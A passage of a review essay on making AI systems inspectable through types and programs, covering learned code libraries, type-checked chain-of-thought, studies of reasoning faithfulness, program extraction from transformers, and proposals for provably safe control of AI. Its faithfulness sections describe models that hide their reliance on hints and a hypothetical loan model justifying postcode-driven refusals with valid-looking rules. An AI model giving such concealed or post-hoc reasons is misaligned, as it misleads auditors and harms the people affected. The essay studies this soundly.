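The authors supplied the types, the rules, the physics and the sequence of steps, which the program had to recover by putting the permitted operations in the right order. They based the sequence on the historian John Norton's account of what could have led Einstein to his conclusion, so the history is partly conjecture.

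One experiment compared three search methods over 150 runs: plain enumeration, a search guided by probabilities, and one that also used a neural network. With hand-written restrictions on the search, the method guided by probabilities alone did best and enumeration did worst. Without those restrictions, the method with the neural network needed far fewer attempts than the other two, which rarely succeeded.

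The experiment measured how efficiently a program could find a known answer. It didn't produce a new concept or learn types from data, and it didn't test whether physicists find the typed version clearer than Norton's prose. It therefore offers little support for the idea that machines can learn typed knowledge by themselves.

### A world-model that people could read like software

All these systems learn small libraries for narrow tasks. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) proposes learning a symbolic model of the world that is powerful enough to help solve major scientific problems, such as how to enhance human intelligence. Reading the model should be like understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would take a lot of work but would not require a scientific revolution.

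The agenda requires a symbolic language, but Python would do as well as type theory. In the discussion below the post, Ruthenis mentions "something like a system of types", by which he means that when people recognise a new thing as a fruit, they assume that it has a taste and contains calories. He doesn't propose to have a type checker examine the model.

Ruthenis expects a readable result partly because people already understand a complicated world despite their limited working memory. They do this by dividing things into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells. He infers that the world itself has a structure people can learn in small steps.

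He also argues that a powerful enough compression method should produce this well-organised hierarchy, because the shortest complete description of a large body of data would state each regularity only once, at the highest level where it applies. If researchers measure the description's length in Python, the result will be in a language they can read.

If the world is easier to describe in some alien language, the compressor would first have to define that language in Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to consist of simple steps that people could follow. He argues that it wouldn't be a neural network, because every weight would add to the length. He also says that translating a program between two general-purpose languages adds only a fixed amount to its length, however large the program is.

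This last argument doesn't show that the translation would be readable. A Python program can consist of a short interpreter for an alien language, followed by a billion lines in that language. The interpreter does add only a fixed length, but a Python programmer couldn't read the billion lines without learning the language. Whether the translation is readable therefore depends on whether the language's definitions actually form a chain of simple steps.

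The agenda has not yet produced a working system. In September 2025, Ruthenis described one part of the theory as well developed, another as not yet formalised, and a third, how to divide raw data into suitable sets of examples, as almost untouched. He considered three to five years an optimistic estimate for the whole project.

### Size and labour

One commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and easy to interpret. He cited Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that a program able to learn to predict all sequences up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Ruthenis accepted the theorem but pointed out that a complex object can still be well organised. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, yet people easily find what they need in it.

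The comparison works for looking things up but less well for ruling out errors, which is often an inspector's task. To confirm that the model contains no dangerous error, someone would have to read every part the answer depends on. In LILO's library, for example, questions about large and small objects depend on a faulty function one level down.

Another commenter asked how the system would know what to learn, since one could study even the wrinkles in shirts endlessly. An agent with goals would know which facts were worth pursuing, but Ruthenis wants a model without goals. He replied that people could choose the training data and combine the model's concepts themselves.

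Another objection was that computing power is growing quickly while the number of people who can build interpretable systems is not, so the same effort might achieve more if it went into ordinary neural networks. By the time AI could supply the missing labour, it might be able to do most jobs anyway. Ruthenis answered that every stage except the final reading would be automatic and that people would only have to read the modules they cared about, and he suggested that language models could help with the reading. This would save time, but the inspector would depend on an explanation from a neural network, which is what the symbolic model was supposed to avoid.

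A researcher in program synthesis doubted that the approach was new, since the field has used neural networks to guide its searches for years and researchers have proposed hierarchical representations for decades. Ruthenis replied that his tools came from other fields and offered to explain his advantage in private. DreamCoder partly supports the doubt. It already combines compression with a hierarchy of concepts, yet it took about a year of processor time to learn the basic list functions.

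### Does compression make knowledge readable?

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from compression. He thinks a fairly short and elegant program could learn to be intelligent, but would modify itself until it looked like noise. Perfectly compressed data contain no remaining patterns, so they look random to anyone who can't decode them. Wyeth labels the essay "intuitive speculation" and supports only some of its steps mathematically.

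A commenter on the essay asked whether an intelligent program's source code would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, it would also have to include countless similar facts, and nobody could read it all. Otherwise the program would have to learn them, and a readable learning procedure can still produce knowledge that is hard to read, as the fairly simple procedure for training a large language model does.

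Ruthenis and Wyeth have different stages of compression in mind. Some compression helps the reader, as when DreamCoder replaces 32 function calls with five. But the shortest possible description leaves out everything the computer doesn't need, including repetition, examples and explanatory names. For example, a compressor that minimized the number of letters would rename quarter_turn to q. Ruthenis expects some of this trouble and compares it to code golf, in which programmers write the shortest program they can, usually at the expense of clarity. He hopes practical adjustments will fix it. LILO's descriptions are one such adjustment, since they lengthen the library to make it clearer.

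## Type-checking a language model's written reasoning

DreamCoder and LILO answer by running the programs they learned, so anyone who reads a program can see what produces the answer. A language model instead computes its answer using its weights. It usually writes out intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps are easy to read, but they are faithful only if the model uses them to reach its answer. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) proposes type-checking the steps and calls a successful check a "strong, verifiable certificate" of faithfulness.

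### A type for each step

Perrier tried this on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems at school level. OpenAI's model GPT-5 writes a short program that consists of premises, operations and an answer. Each operation has to follow a rule schema, which is a template with a type:

```
Extract-Number : String → ℚ
Compute-Add    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Compute-Mul    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Therefore      : ℚ → Answer
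```

Here ℚ is the type of fractions, including whole numbers. Numbers also have units, such as usd for dollars and count for countable things. The program can add two numbers only if they have the same unit. Multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and the rules forbid dividing by dollars.

The checker turns the program into a graph. Some nodes stand for typed values, such as 500 dollars, and others for operations. Arrows lead from the inputs of an operation to the operation, and from there to its result. Perrier measures five properties of the graph:

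- *Coverage* is the share of steps that the checker could type and add to the graph.
- *Evidence validity* is the share of steps whose preconditions hold. For example, an addition needs two numbers.
- *Unit validity* is the share of calculations whose units fit.
- *Path existence* is 1 if a typed path leads from the premises to the conclusion, and 0 if not.
- *Minimal path size* is the number of steps on the shortest such path.

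GPT-5 writes several solutions to each question, and a gate then filters them. The relaxed gate requires a path and an evidence validity of at least 0.30. The strict gate requires a path, consistent numbers, and at least 0.80 for both evidence and units. The system gives the most common answer among the solutions that pass, or no answer if none pass.

Elsewhere in the paper, Perrier sets the minimum for evidence validity at 0.60 for certification in general and 0.50 for the strict gate, but the results use 0.30 for the relaxed gate and 0.80 for the strict one. Any threshold below 1 departs from ordinary type checking, which rejects a proof if a single step is bad. A solution can pass the relaxed gate even if 70 per cent of its steps fail their preconditions.

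### One problem, three derivations

In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spent 500 dollars in May and 60 dollars less in June, and the question is how much he spent in total. Typed by hand, the solution is:

```
v1 = 500             : usd
v2 = 60              : usd
t1 = v1 − v2 = 440   : usd
t2 = v1 + t1 = 940   : usd
Therefore 940
```

The subtraction and the addition each combine two amounts in dollars, so their results are also in dollars. Both operations meet their preconditions, and a path leads from the premises to the conclusion, so the solution passes both gates.

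In Perrier's example, the model labelled the 60 as a count. The subtraction then takes a count from an amount of money, which breaks the unit rule. Only one of the two calculations has valid units, so the solution fails the strict gate. It passes the relaxed gate, which ignores units. (According to Perrier's description of the graph, the checker excludes an invalid step. That would remove the 440 and break the path, but the example keeps the step.)

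Now suppose that the model reads "less" as "more":

```
t1 = v1 + v2 = 560     : usd
t2 = v1 + t1 = 1,060   : usd
Therefore 1,060
```

All the units fit, the sums are right and the path is complete, so this solution gets a perfect score.

| Derivation | Answer | Unit validity | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 940 | 2/2 | passes | passes |
| 60 labelled as a count | 940 | 1/2 | passes | fails |
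| "Less" read as "more" | 1,060 | 2/2 | passes | passes |

The strict gate rejects a right answer because of a wrong label and accepts a wrong answer. The rule about division causes similar trouble, because finding how many 5-dollar tickets 940 dollars will buy requires dividing dollars by dollars.

Perrier bases the method on propositions as types, but ℚ makes a very weak proposition, since any fraction at all is a term of it. A type that could certify Joseph's total would have to state the problem:

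```
Σjune:ℚ. Σtotal:ℚ. (june = 500 − 60) × (total = 500 + june)
```

With 440 and 940, refl proves both equations. No term of this type has 1,060 as its total. Somebody still has to translate the English question into the type, and could misread "less" while doing so.

### Results without an untyped comparison

Perrier reports results for 199 questions. GPT-5 got 19.6 per cent right when it gave answers without steps. The typed system got 69.8 per cent right with the relaxed gate and 54.3 per cent with the strict one, which scores lower because the system gives no answer more often. These percentages correspond to 139 right answers out of the 140 questions for which at least one solution passed the relaxed gate, and 108 out of 112 for the strict gate, so the system was nearly always right when it answered.

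Solutions that passed the relaxed gate were also more likely to be correct, at 87.2 per cent compared with 40.9 per cent for those that failed.

None of this shows that the types caused the improvement, because the answer-only baseline lacks both types and written steps. A fair baseline would let GPT-5 write ordinary steps and take the most common answer. Perrier's outline of the software lists such baselines, but the paper doesn't report their scores.

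The closest thing to an untyped comparison is an ablation study, in which Perrier removed one component at a time. Accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent without type checking and to 35.7 per cent when all solutions could vote, whether or not they passed the gate. These figures would support the case for types, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Counting both the solutions that passed the gate and those that failed, 762 out of 1,200 were correct, or 63.5 per cent. If the vote was right on only 35.7 per cent of questions, an average of at least 43 per cent of the solutions to the other questions must have been correct and still lost the vote.

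If the 63.5 per cent figure is accurate, most of the improvement came from GPT-5 before the gate removed any solutions. Even the rejected solutions were correct about twice as often as the answer-only baseline.

The number of solutions is puzzling too. Perrier states that every experiment used three samples per question, which would make 597 solutions, not 1,200. The relaxed gate supposedly accepted 586 solutions to 140 questions, an average of more than four per question. Six samples for each of 200 questions would make 1,200, but the paper doesn't mention using six samples.

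Results from other researchers also cast doubt on the benefit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a much smaller and older model than GPT-5, solved 86.5 per cent of 879 GSM8K questions while writing its steps in ordinary language. The two samples of questions differ, but GPT-5 should have matched this score easily. Perrier mentions that the software often cut off GPT-5's output, which may have lowered its scores.

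*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of control that Perrier's experiment lacks, though with Python code instead of typed steps. Six models worked on 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting and graph problems. They got 17.2 per cent right when they reasoned in plain language, and 17.4 per cent when they wrote a program and worked out its result themselves. When a computer ran the same programs, the figure rose to 48.8 per cent. In this experiment, formal notation made no measurable difference when the language model carried out the steps itself.

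### From well-typed to faithful

Perrier argues that a faithful chain of thought is like a well-typed program, and infers that a chain that converts into a well-typed program is faithful. This doesn't follow, because a type checker can test only whether the steps are valid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the faithfulness of a written trace and the validity of its steps as separate matters.

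Suppose GPT-5's training data included Joseph's problem and its answer, 940, and the model memorized the answer. When prompted for typed steps, it writes the correct derivation above. A second model that actually subtracted and then added might write an identical derivation. The type checker receives only the text, so it must give both derivations the same result. A more sophisticated type system would have the same limitation.

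A well-typed derivation may not give the real reason for a model's decision, which hardly matters in a school exercise but would matter a great deal in a bank. Suppose a language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, then justifies the refusal with a rule that the bank may refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income. The applicant owes 16,000 euros and earns 30,000, so every premise is true and the derivation is well typed. A second applicant with the same debts and income lives in a better area, and the model approves her loan under a rule that the bank may lend to anyone with ten years of punctual repayments. This derivation is also valid, but the first applicant has repaid punctually for ten years too. An auditor could check every derivation without finding a mistake and still be unable to predict the next decision.

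Perrier offers some evidence on faithfulness. In 43 per cent of cases, every operation in the typed program matched a line in the model's chain of thought. In another 38 per cent, at least half of the operations did, and in the remaining 19 per cent, fewer than half did. But GPT-5 wrote both the program and the chain of thought, and it could have written both after reaching an answer. Perrier suggests that certification filters out the weak matches, although his caption labels these percentages as results for certified solutions. He also concedes that the written steps need not be what determines the model's output.

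### Does the text drive the answer?

Several experiments have tested this directly. One method is to put a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions doing so. In a 2025 study that Jia and Mu cite, models trained to reason mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes later research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is settled.

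Jia and Mu took solutions that Gemma 2 had got right, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model relied on its written steps, the error should have spoiled the answer. It did so in only 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, the benchmark that Perrier used, compared with 22.3 per cent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The type of error doesn't explain the difference, because numerical errors in the arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard spoiled 64.5 per cent of answers.

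A low figure doesn't prove that the model ignored its original steps, since it may have noticed the error and gone back to the question. Jia and Mu asked another language model to judge whether Gemma 2 had corrected the error openly or bypassed it silently. Among the cases where the answer stayed the same, the share of silent bypasses ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the judge's instructions. Two human annotators found more silent bypasses than the judge did with its standard instructions.

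Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, reached a more favourable result by changing the model's internal state and leaving the text alone. Their questions are chains of lookups about invented names. For example, the prompt might contain the facts that Dax's friend is Blick and Blick's teacher is Wug, and ask for the teacher of Dax's friend. The test then works as follows:

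1. The model answers the question and writes "Blick" as its first step.
2. The researchers change the prompt so that Dax's friend is Fep, whose teacher is Zod. They run the model again and record its internal state where it writes "Fep".
3. They return to the first run and insert the recorded state where the model wrote "Blick". If the answer changes from Wug to Zod, the model was using that step.

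In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9 per cent of the steps. Inserting the same state at a random position had this effect only 11.3 per cent of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8 per cent overall, but it fell from 68.4 per cent on chains of two lookups to 29.7 per cent on chains of six. Editing the text instead changed Qwen3-4B's answer for 88.2 per cent of steps, so this simpler test made the reasoning look more faithful than it was.

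These numbers are far higher than those for GSM8K, probably because each new lookup starts from the name that the model has just written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Small models and artificial lookups are a narrow basis for a general rule, but these results suggest that a typed chain of thought is less likely to be faithful on easy problems, where a model can often do without the steps.

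Giving the steps a formal structure doesn't by itself solve the problem. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models that filled in a checklist, a query or a program trace before deciding. In each task, a fixed rule determines the decision from this structure, so every edit has one correct consequence. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave an answer that matched its own program trace 74 per cent of the time. After the researchers changed a value in the trace, its answer matched the edited version only 17 per cent of the time. The model could work out the result from the program itself. When it graded chemistry answers by adding up points from a checklist, its grade matched the checklist 83 per cent of the time both before and after an edit.

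On most tasks, the models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. A doctor who corrected an entry in a diagnostic checklist might therefore find that the diagnosis didn't change.

Researchers also look for signs of unfaithful reasoning inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for instance, compares how a model's internal states and its text develop, on the hypothesis that they diverge when the reasoning is unfaithful.

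### When a checked answer is enough

In mathematics, it doesn't matter how a model found its answer if the derivation is valid. People who trust Lean's kernel can accept a proof without knowing how a language model came up with it. Likewise, if a type states Joseph's problem correctly and a checker accepts 940, the total is right even if GPT-5 guessed it.

This works if the type expresses everything the reader wants to know and the premises are true. Perrier's types don't meet the first condition, which is why the answer 1,060 passes the check. The loan derivations might meet both conditions for someone who only wants to know whether the bank's rules allowed each decision. They would not show whether the bank discriminates by postcode or what it will decide next week, because those questions are about what causes the decisions, and a proof that the rules allowed a decision doesn't show what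 caused it.

### Running the steps

The obvious remedy is to let a program carry out the reasoning steps and return the result. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a question into a formal language and a separate solver derives the answer. The paper says the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful if the translation is correct. *SymbolLKG* (2026) claims that a similar design is more interpretable than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning can be. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), which also uses a solver, acknowledges that the language model may make mistakes in translation.

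*LogicTrack* (2026) uses a solver to check each step as the model writes it. The solver assumes that the premises are true and the step's conclusion is false, then looks for a contradiction, which would show that the conclusion follows from the premises. If Joseph's June spending equals 500 − 60, the claim that it was 560 fails this test, so the check is much stronger than Perrier's. But checking a step doesn't show that the model used it.

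Somov and colleagues found that the gap between the original and edited structures largely disappeared when the model passed the structure to an external tool that calculated the decision. Changing the steps then changes the answer, because the tool's output is used as the answer.

Running the program doesn't show why the model wrote those steps. A model that has memorized the number 940 could write a program that just returns 940, or could work backwards from it to a plausible calculation. In the bank example, the model could still use the postcode to choose between the rule about debts and the rule about punctual repayment. The bank could prevent this by fixing one procedure for all applicants, so that the model only copies the figures from the application. The typed rules would then produce the decisions, but people would have written those rules.

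In *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, Anantharangachar (2026) tries to have a system construct the whole procedure. The system first assigns a problem to a family of theorems, such as group theory. The family supplies types of objects and states, and operators that change one state into another. Like the taxi actions in PDDL, each operator has preconditions and effects. Suppose a problem involves a 12-element group with a 4-element subgroup. The operator that calculates the subgroup's index can run only after the system has identified the subgroup. The operator then divides 12 by 4 and adds the result, 3, to the state. The system records the sequence of states and operators so an inspector can replay it.

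The evaluation used questions derived from MMLU. The system assigned a theorem family to 99.9 per cent of them, but carried out at least one valid change of state for only 42.4 per cent, and the same share could be replayed successfully. Yet the paper reports that the system reached its goal on every question. Since the paper defines the goal as a state that the operators lead to, more than half of the questions must have counted as solved without any valid step. The paper doesn't report how many final answers were correct. On a curated set of problems with known solutions, the system reached the goal and replayed the steps 90 per cent of the time.

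An ablation study gives a different success rate for the full system, 86.6 per cent. Removing the theorem families lowered the rate to 77.9 per cent, and removing the objects and operators that come with them lowered it to 62.4 per cent. Removing any one of the planner, the states or the checks on the states' properties did not change the rate. An inspector who replayed the recorded states would therefore be examining a part of the system that made no difference to its success rate in this study.

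## Turning trained neural networks into typed programs

The reasoning steps a language model writes may not match what its network computes, so some researchers try to make the computation itself readable. They either extract a program from a trained network or train a restricted network that can be converted directly into a program.

### Representations as types

In his 2015 essay *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that networks already contain something like types. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and researchers call these lists representations of the input. Two layers work together only if the later one receives the kind of representation it learned to use, just as two functions fit together only if one returns the type the other accepts. The forum post *On Machine Learning and Programming Languages*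 quotes Olah's thesis that deep learning "studies a connection between optimization and functional programming".

Olah also matched kinds of network to standard functions. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. Functional programmers call this pattern a fold and use it, for example, to add up a list. *神经网络与函数式编程(三)怎么解释神经网络?* (atry, 2017) expresses such a network with Scala's built-in fold function.

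However, no type checker enforces the types in this analogy. Suppose two people separately train networks to recognise handwritten digits, and both networks have the same two halves:

```
first  : Vec 784 → Vec 100
second : Vec 100 → Vec 10
```

Suppose two trained networks each pass a list of 100 real numbers, which has type Vec 100, from their first half to their second. If someone joins the first half of one network to the second half of the other, the type checker accepts the result because the lengths match. But the two networks probably use the 100 numbers in different ways, so the combination would usually give wrong answers. *Compositional Deep Learning in Futhark* presents a library that uses types to control how programmers put layers together. A type checker can enforce only what a programmer has declared, though, and nobody declares what the 100 numbers mean, because training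 determines that.

### Graphs with vectors inside

In 2021, Eric Drexler proposed quasilinguistic neural representations, which would make part of the structure explicit. They are graphs whose nodes carry embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers. Drexler compares the embeddings to words and the graph to grammar, although an embedding can describe a face in more detail than a paragraph could. An AI system would store many of these graphs outside its main network and search for the relevant ones.

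Suppose a bank's system links a node for Ana to a node for her business, and links the business to a loan. An inspector could find the entries about Ana, see how they are connected, and delete one to test whether the bank's decision changes. If the links had types, a checker could reject a link between the wrong kinds of node. But the business node might contain several hundred numbers that the inspector couldn't interpret.

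Drexler expects training to produce parts with distinct meanings, many of which people could translate roughly into ordinary language. In his worst plausible case, people could tell that an entry was about stars rather than molecules, but not what information about stars it contained. He argues for these expectations without testing them on a working system. He notes that a network could absorb the contents of the store for frequent use. Deleting Ana's entry from the store might then have no effect, because a copy would remain in the network's weights.

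### A transformer that converts into Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, went further and trained networks in which every variable is readable. They started from the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Its attention heads move information between positions, and its feed-forward layers transform the numbers at each position. In an ordinary transformer, several components can write to the same numbers, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Friedman and colleagues imposed these restrictions:

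- Each variable has its own place in the list. A component reads a few chosen variables and writes its result as a new one.
- A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of values, such as the letters in the input. A categorical attention head looks for the nearest position that matches a learned rule and copies a value from it.
- A numerical variable holds a whole number. A numerical attention head adds up values from all matching positions, which allows it to count.
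- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table with two inputs.

In one task, the input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network has to return the number that followed this letter earlier. For the input a1b2b2a, the learned program works like this:

1. At every position, the first head copies the preceding symbol. At the 1 it writes "a", and at each 2 it writes "b".
2. At the final "a", the second head looks for the nearest position where the first head wrote "a", and finds the 1.
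3. It copies the 1, which is the answer.

A converter then writes each head as a Python function. The rule for the letter "a" in the second head, for example, becomes

```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
```

The converter also works out the type of each variable by following the computation. Since the first head copies symbols, the values of attn_1_output must be symbols too. These types make the code easier to read, but the network learned the rules without a type checker.

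Training adjusts a network in small steps, which makes it hard to train a head to select exactly one variable. The network therefore starts with weighted mixtures of variables, and training gradually shifts the weights until one variable dominates each mixture. The converter then discards the others. People who run the resulting program instead of the original network can read the code that produces the answers.

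### Accuracy and length

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs and measured token accuracy, the share of individual output symbols that are correct. This measure gives partial credit to a sorting answer with one wrong number, even though the list as a whole is wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) therefore trained new models on these tasks and also counted fully correct answers. The table shows the best result for each task. Its line counts are for the 2023 programs after automatic shortening.

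| Task | Token accuracy, 2023 (%) | Lines of Python, 2023 | Complete answers right, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 99.79 | 713 | 99.79 |
| Count how often each item occurs | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Count how many distinct items are equally frequent | 98.40 | 423 | 97.45 |
| Sort a list | 99.83 | 635 | 100 |
| Rank items by frequency | 75.69 | 666 | 16.45 |
| Check brackets of one kind | 99.30 | 892 | 98.60 |
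| Check brackets of two kinds | 99.09 | 733 | 95.75 |

The new ranking program got 82.89 per cent of symbols right but only 16.45 per cent of complete answers. Lee and colleagues also tried addition, where 75.12 per cent of symbols and 2.73 per cent of complete answers were right.

The programs are much longer than the tasks require. Friedman and colleagues give a three-statement handwritten method for reversing a list, whereas the learned program has 713 lines. One sorting program uses many rules of thumb. For example, if one head finds a 1, it makes 1 a more likely answer near the start of the list. The program chooses each answer by adding up the scores from such rules. The scores are ordinary learned weights, so part of the knowledge is still numerical.

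Standard transformers were more accurate on most of the tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum input length and the vocabulary, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case. The restricted networks did better on language tasks, where they came within three points of small standard transformers on four text classification tasks and beat them at finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports.

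Friedman and colleagues call the programs easy to interpret, but acknowledge that they can be "complicated and non-intuitive". They didn't test interpretability with readers, and no one appears to have done so since. In the closest study, from *Summarization Programs* (2022), people tried to predict the steps a different system used to write summaries. The paper reports encouraging results, but the three participants were co-authors.

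### The program that could not answer seven

Lee and colleagues found that one of their counting programs, which was right on every test example, failed on the input 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program returned 6. The code showed that an attention head correctly counted seven matches, but the program could only output labels from a list that ended at 6, because no training example had required a 7.

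Ordinary types wouldn't have caught this error, because the program always returned a valid label. A dependent type could have caught it by requiring a proof that the answer equals the number of occurrences, since no such proof exists for 6, but somebody would have had to state that requirement.

A related model failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000, so a test of 2,000 examples could easily miss every failure. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which answered every possible input correctly. Inspection succeeded here because reading the code explained the error and suggested a remedy.

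The ranking program was harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should list the numbers from most to least frequent as 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong second number to a head that had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4. But the weights attached to the count subtracted 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4, which put 4 ahead. A version trained on better data returned 4, 1, 1, again because it used a correct count badly.

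Both ranking programs have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but did not recover either program's full algorithm. Even specialists can therefore have every line of a program's code and still not understand it, even when its task can be described in one sentence.

The extracted program can also behave differently from the network. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.50 per cent of answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16 per cent right. If a bank kept using such a network but showed auditors the program, the auditors would be inspecting something that behaves very differently.

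### Programs from ordinary networks

Other researchers extract programs from networks trained without such restrictions. Barez and colleagues trace this back to the 1990s, when researchers turned recurrent networks into finite state machines. These machines have a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process all the way to Python. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

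1. It searches for a small recurrent network that solves the task perfectly on test examples.
2. It simplifies the weights and rounds any that are very close to whole numbers.
3. It groups similar hidden states and treats each group as one state of a finite state machine.
4. It looks for short formulas that describe how the states change, and inserts them into a Python template.

In binary addition, for example, the hidden states formed four tight groups, one for each combination of the bit to write and the bit to carry. Other networks store whole numbers at evenly spaced points. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the distances between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can read them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

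MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 by writing programs from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo could not. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on 30 tasks that a network had learned perfectly, even though these were simple operations on short lists of integers.

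Part of the method also scales badly. MIPS decides which group of states represents which combination of bits by trying every assignment. There are 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

Two papers from 2026 report progress with transformers. *Weights to Code* extracts programs of 22 to 31 lines for tasks such as adding the last two numbers in a sequence. It uses a specially designed transformer, and the choice of components matters. One-layer versions with a single attention head succeeded in all three attempts at this addition task, while those without one failed in all three.

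In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers with a standard design into RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They can translate the whole network if every normalisation step is close enough to linear. The program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove parts that have little effect on the output and replace others with simple operations.

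When a network can handle inputs longer than those it trained on, the method often produces a short program, such as one that finds the most common symbol by counting. It doesn't produce a readable program for networks that can't handle longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks use more tangled mechanisms. This is unfortunate because inspectors have more reason to examine a network that fails in unfamiliar situations than one that generalises well.

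Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if its predictions exactly match the network's on at least 90 per cent of inputs. That much agreement may be enough to identify the algorithm, but a program that differs from the network on one input in ten could miss a rare and dangerous behaviour.

### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, hope to use extraction to control AI systems more intelligent than people. They propose the following division of labour:

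1. Neural networks discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification that the final software must satisfy.
3. AI turns the knowledge into ordinary code.
4. AI proves that the code meets the specification, and secure hardware runs only code that comes with a valid proof.

In the notation of dependent types, with S for the specification, the software and its proof would be a term of

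```
Σp:Program. Meets p S
```

As in Lean, people would not have to trust the author of a proof, because a program could check it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only about 300 lines for one system of formal mathematics.

They argue that the final software doesn't need to contain a neural network. Networks are good at learning because small changes to their weights can gradually improve them. Once a network has found a good algorithm, they expect conventional code to run it with no loss of performance. The restricted networks of Friedman and colleagues, which fell far behind standard transformers as the tasks grew, don't support that expectation. Another extraction method might do better, but nobody has shown that every skill a network learns can be written as a manageable program.

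Writing the specification is another difficulty. Some requirements are fairly easy to state formally, such as that nobody can log in without valid credentials, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with such problems. But people often use neural networks because they can't define what they want. No one has written a formal definition of a tumour in a scan, for instance. If the specification only required the code to agree with the network, the code could be proved correct even where it repeated the network's mistakes.

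Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system can be safe only if a proof of its safety exists. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find it. This is true in principle, but the shortest proof may be a check of every state, which could take far too long. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Even for one small program by Lee and colleagues, an automated solver did not finish checking inputs of total length eight in eight hours, so the researchers had to run the program on every input instead.

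Applying a proof about software to the physical world requires a model of the hardware and its surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro list errors in such models as an open problem.

### Generating code and extracting knowledge

Tegmark and Omohundro consider two ways to turn a network's knowledge into code. The network could write the code itself, or another AI could study its weights. They worry that a system able to put all its own knowledge into code might have to be at least as intelligent as a human. The first method might then become available only after people had built the systems they wanted to control.

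Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, is more hopeful. He conjectures that the more intelligent a neural network is, the larger the fraction of its own knowledge it can extract as code. He compares cats, which can't code, with people, who can express a modest fraction of what they know as code.

He also reports that language models could prove that existing code met its specification in 96 per cent of cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When they had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Newer models may well do better. But these percentages measure how well models write and verify code for a given specification, not how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. For example, a model's ability to write a correct sorting program doesn't help anyone turn its ability to recognise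 faces into a program.

Tegmark offers the conjecture without measurements. A more capable network also knows more, so the extractable share of its knowledge could fall even as the extractable amount grows. If one network could express 20 of its 100 skills as code and a better one could express 100 of its 1,000, the share would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, which is a crude measure of the extractable share, but that result comes from one set of tiny networks and doesn't show how the share changes as networks become more capable.

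Even if the plan succeeds, it may not make the knowledge easier to inspect. Tegmark expects the code and the proof to be too long for people to read, but argues that this doesn't matter because a program can check them. An inspector would know that the software met its specification but might not know how it worked.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

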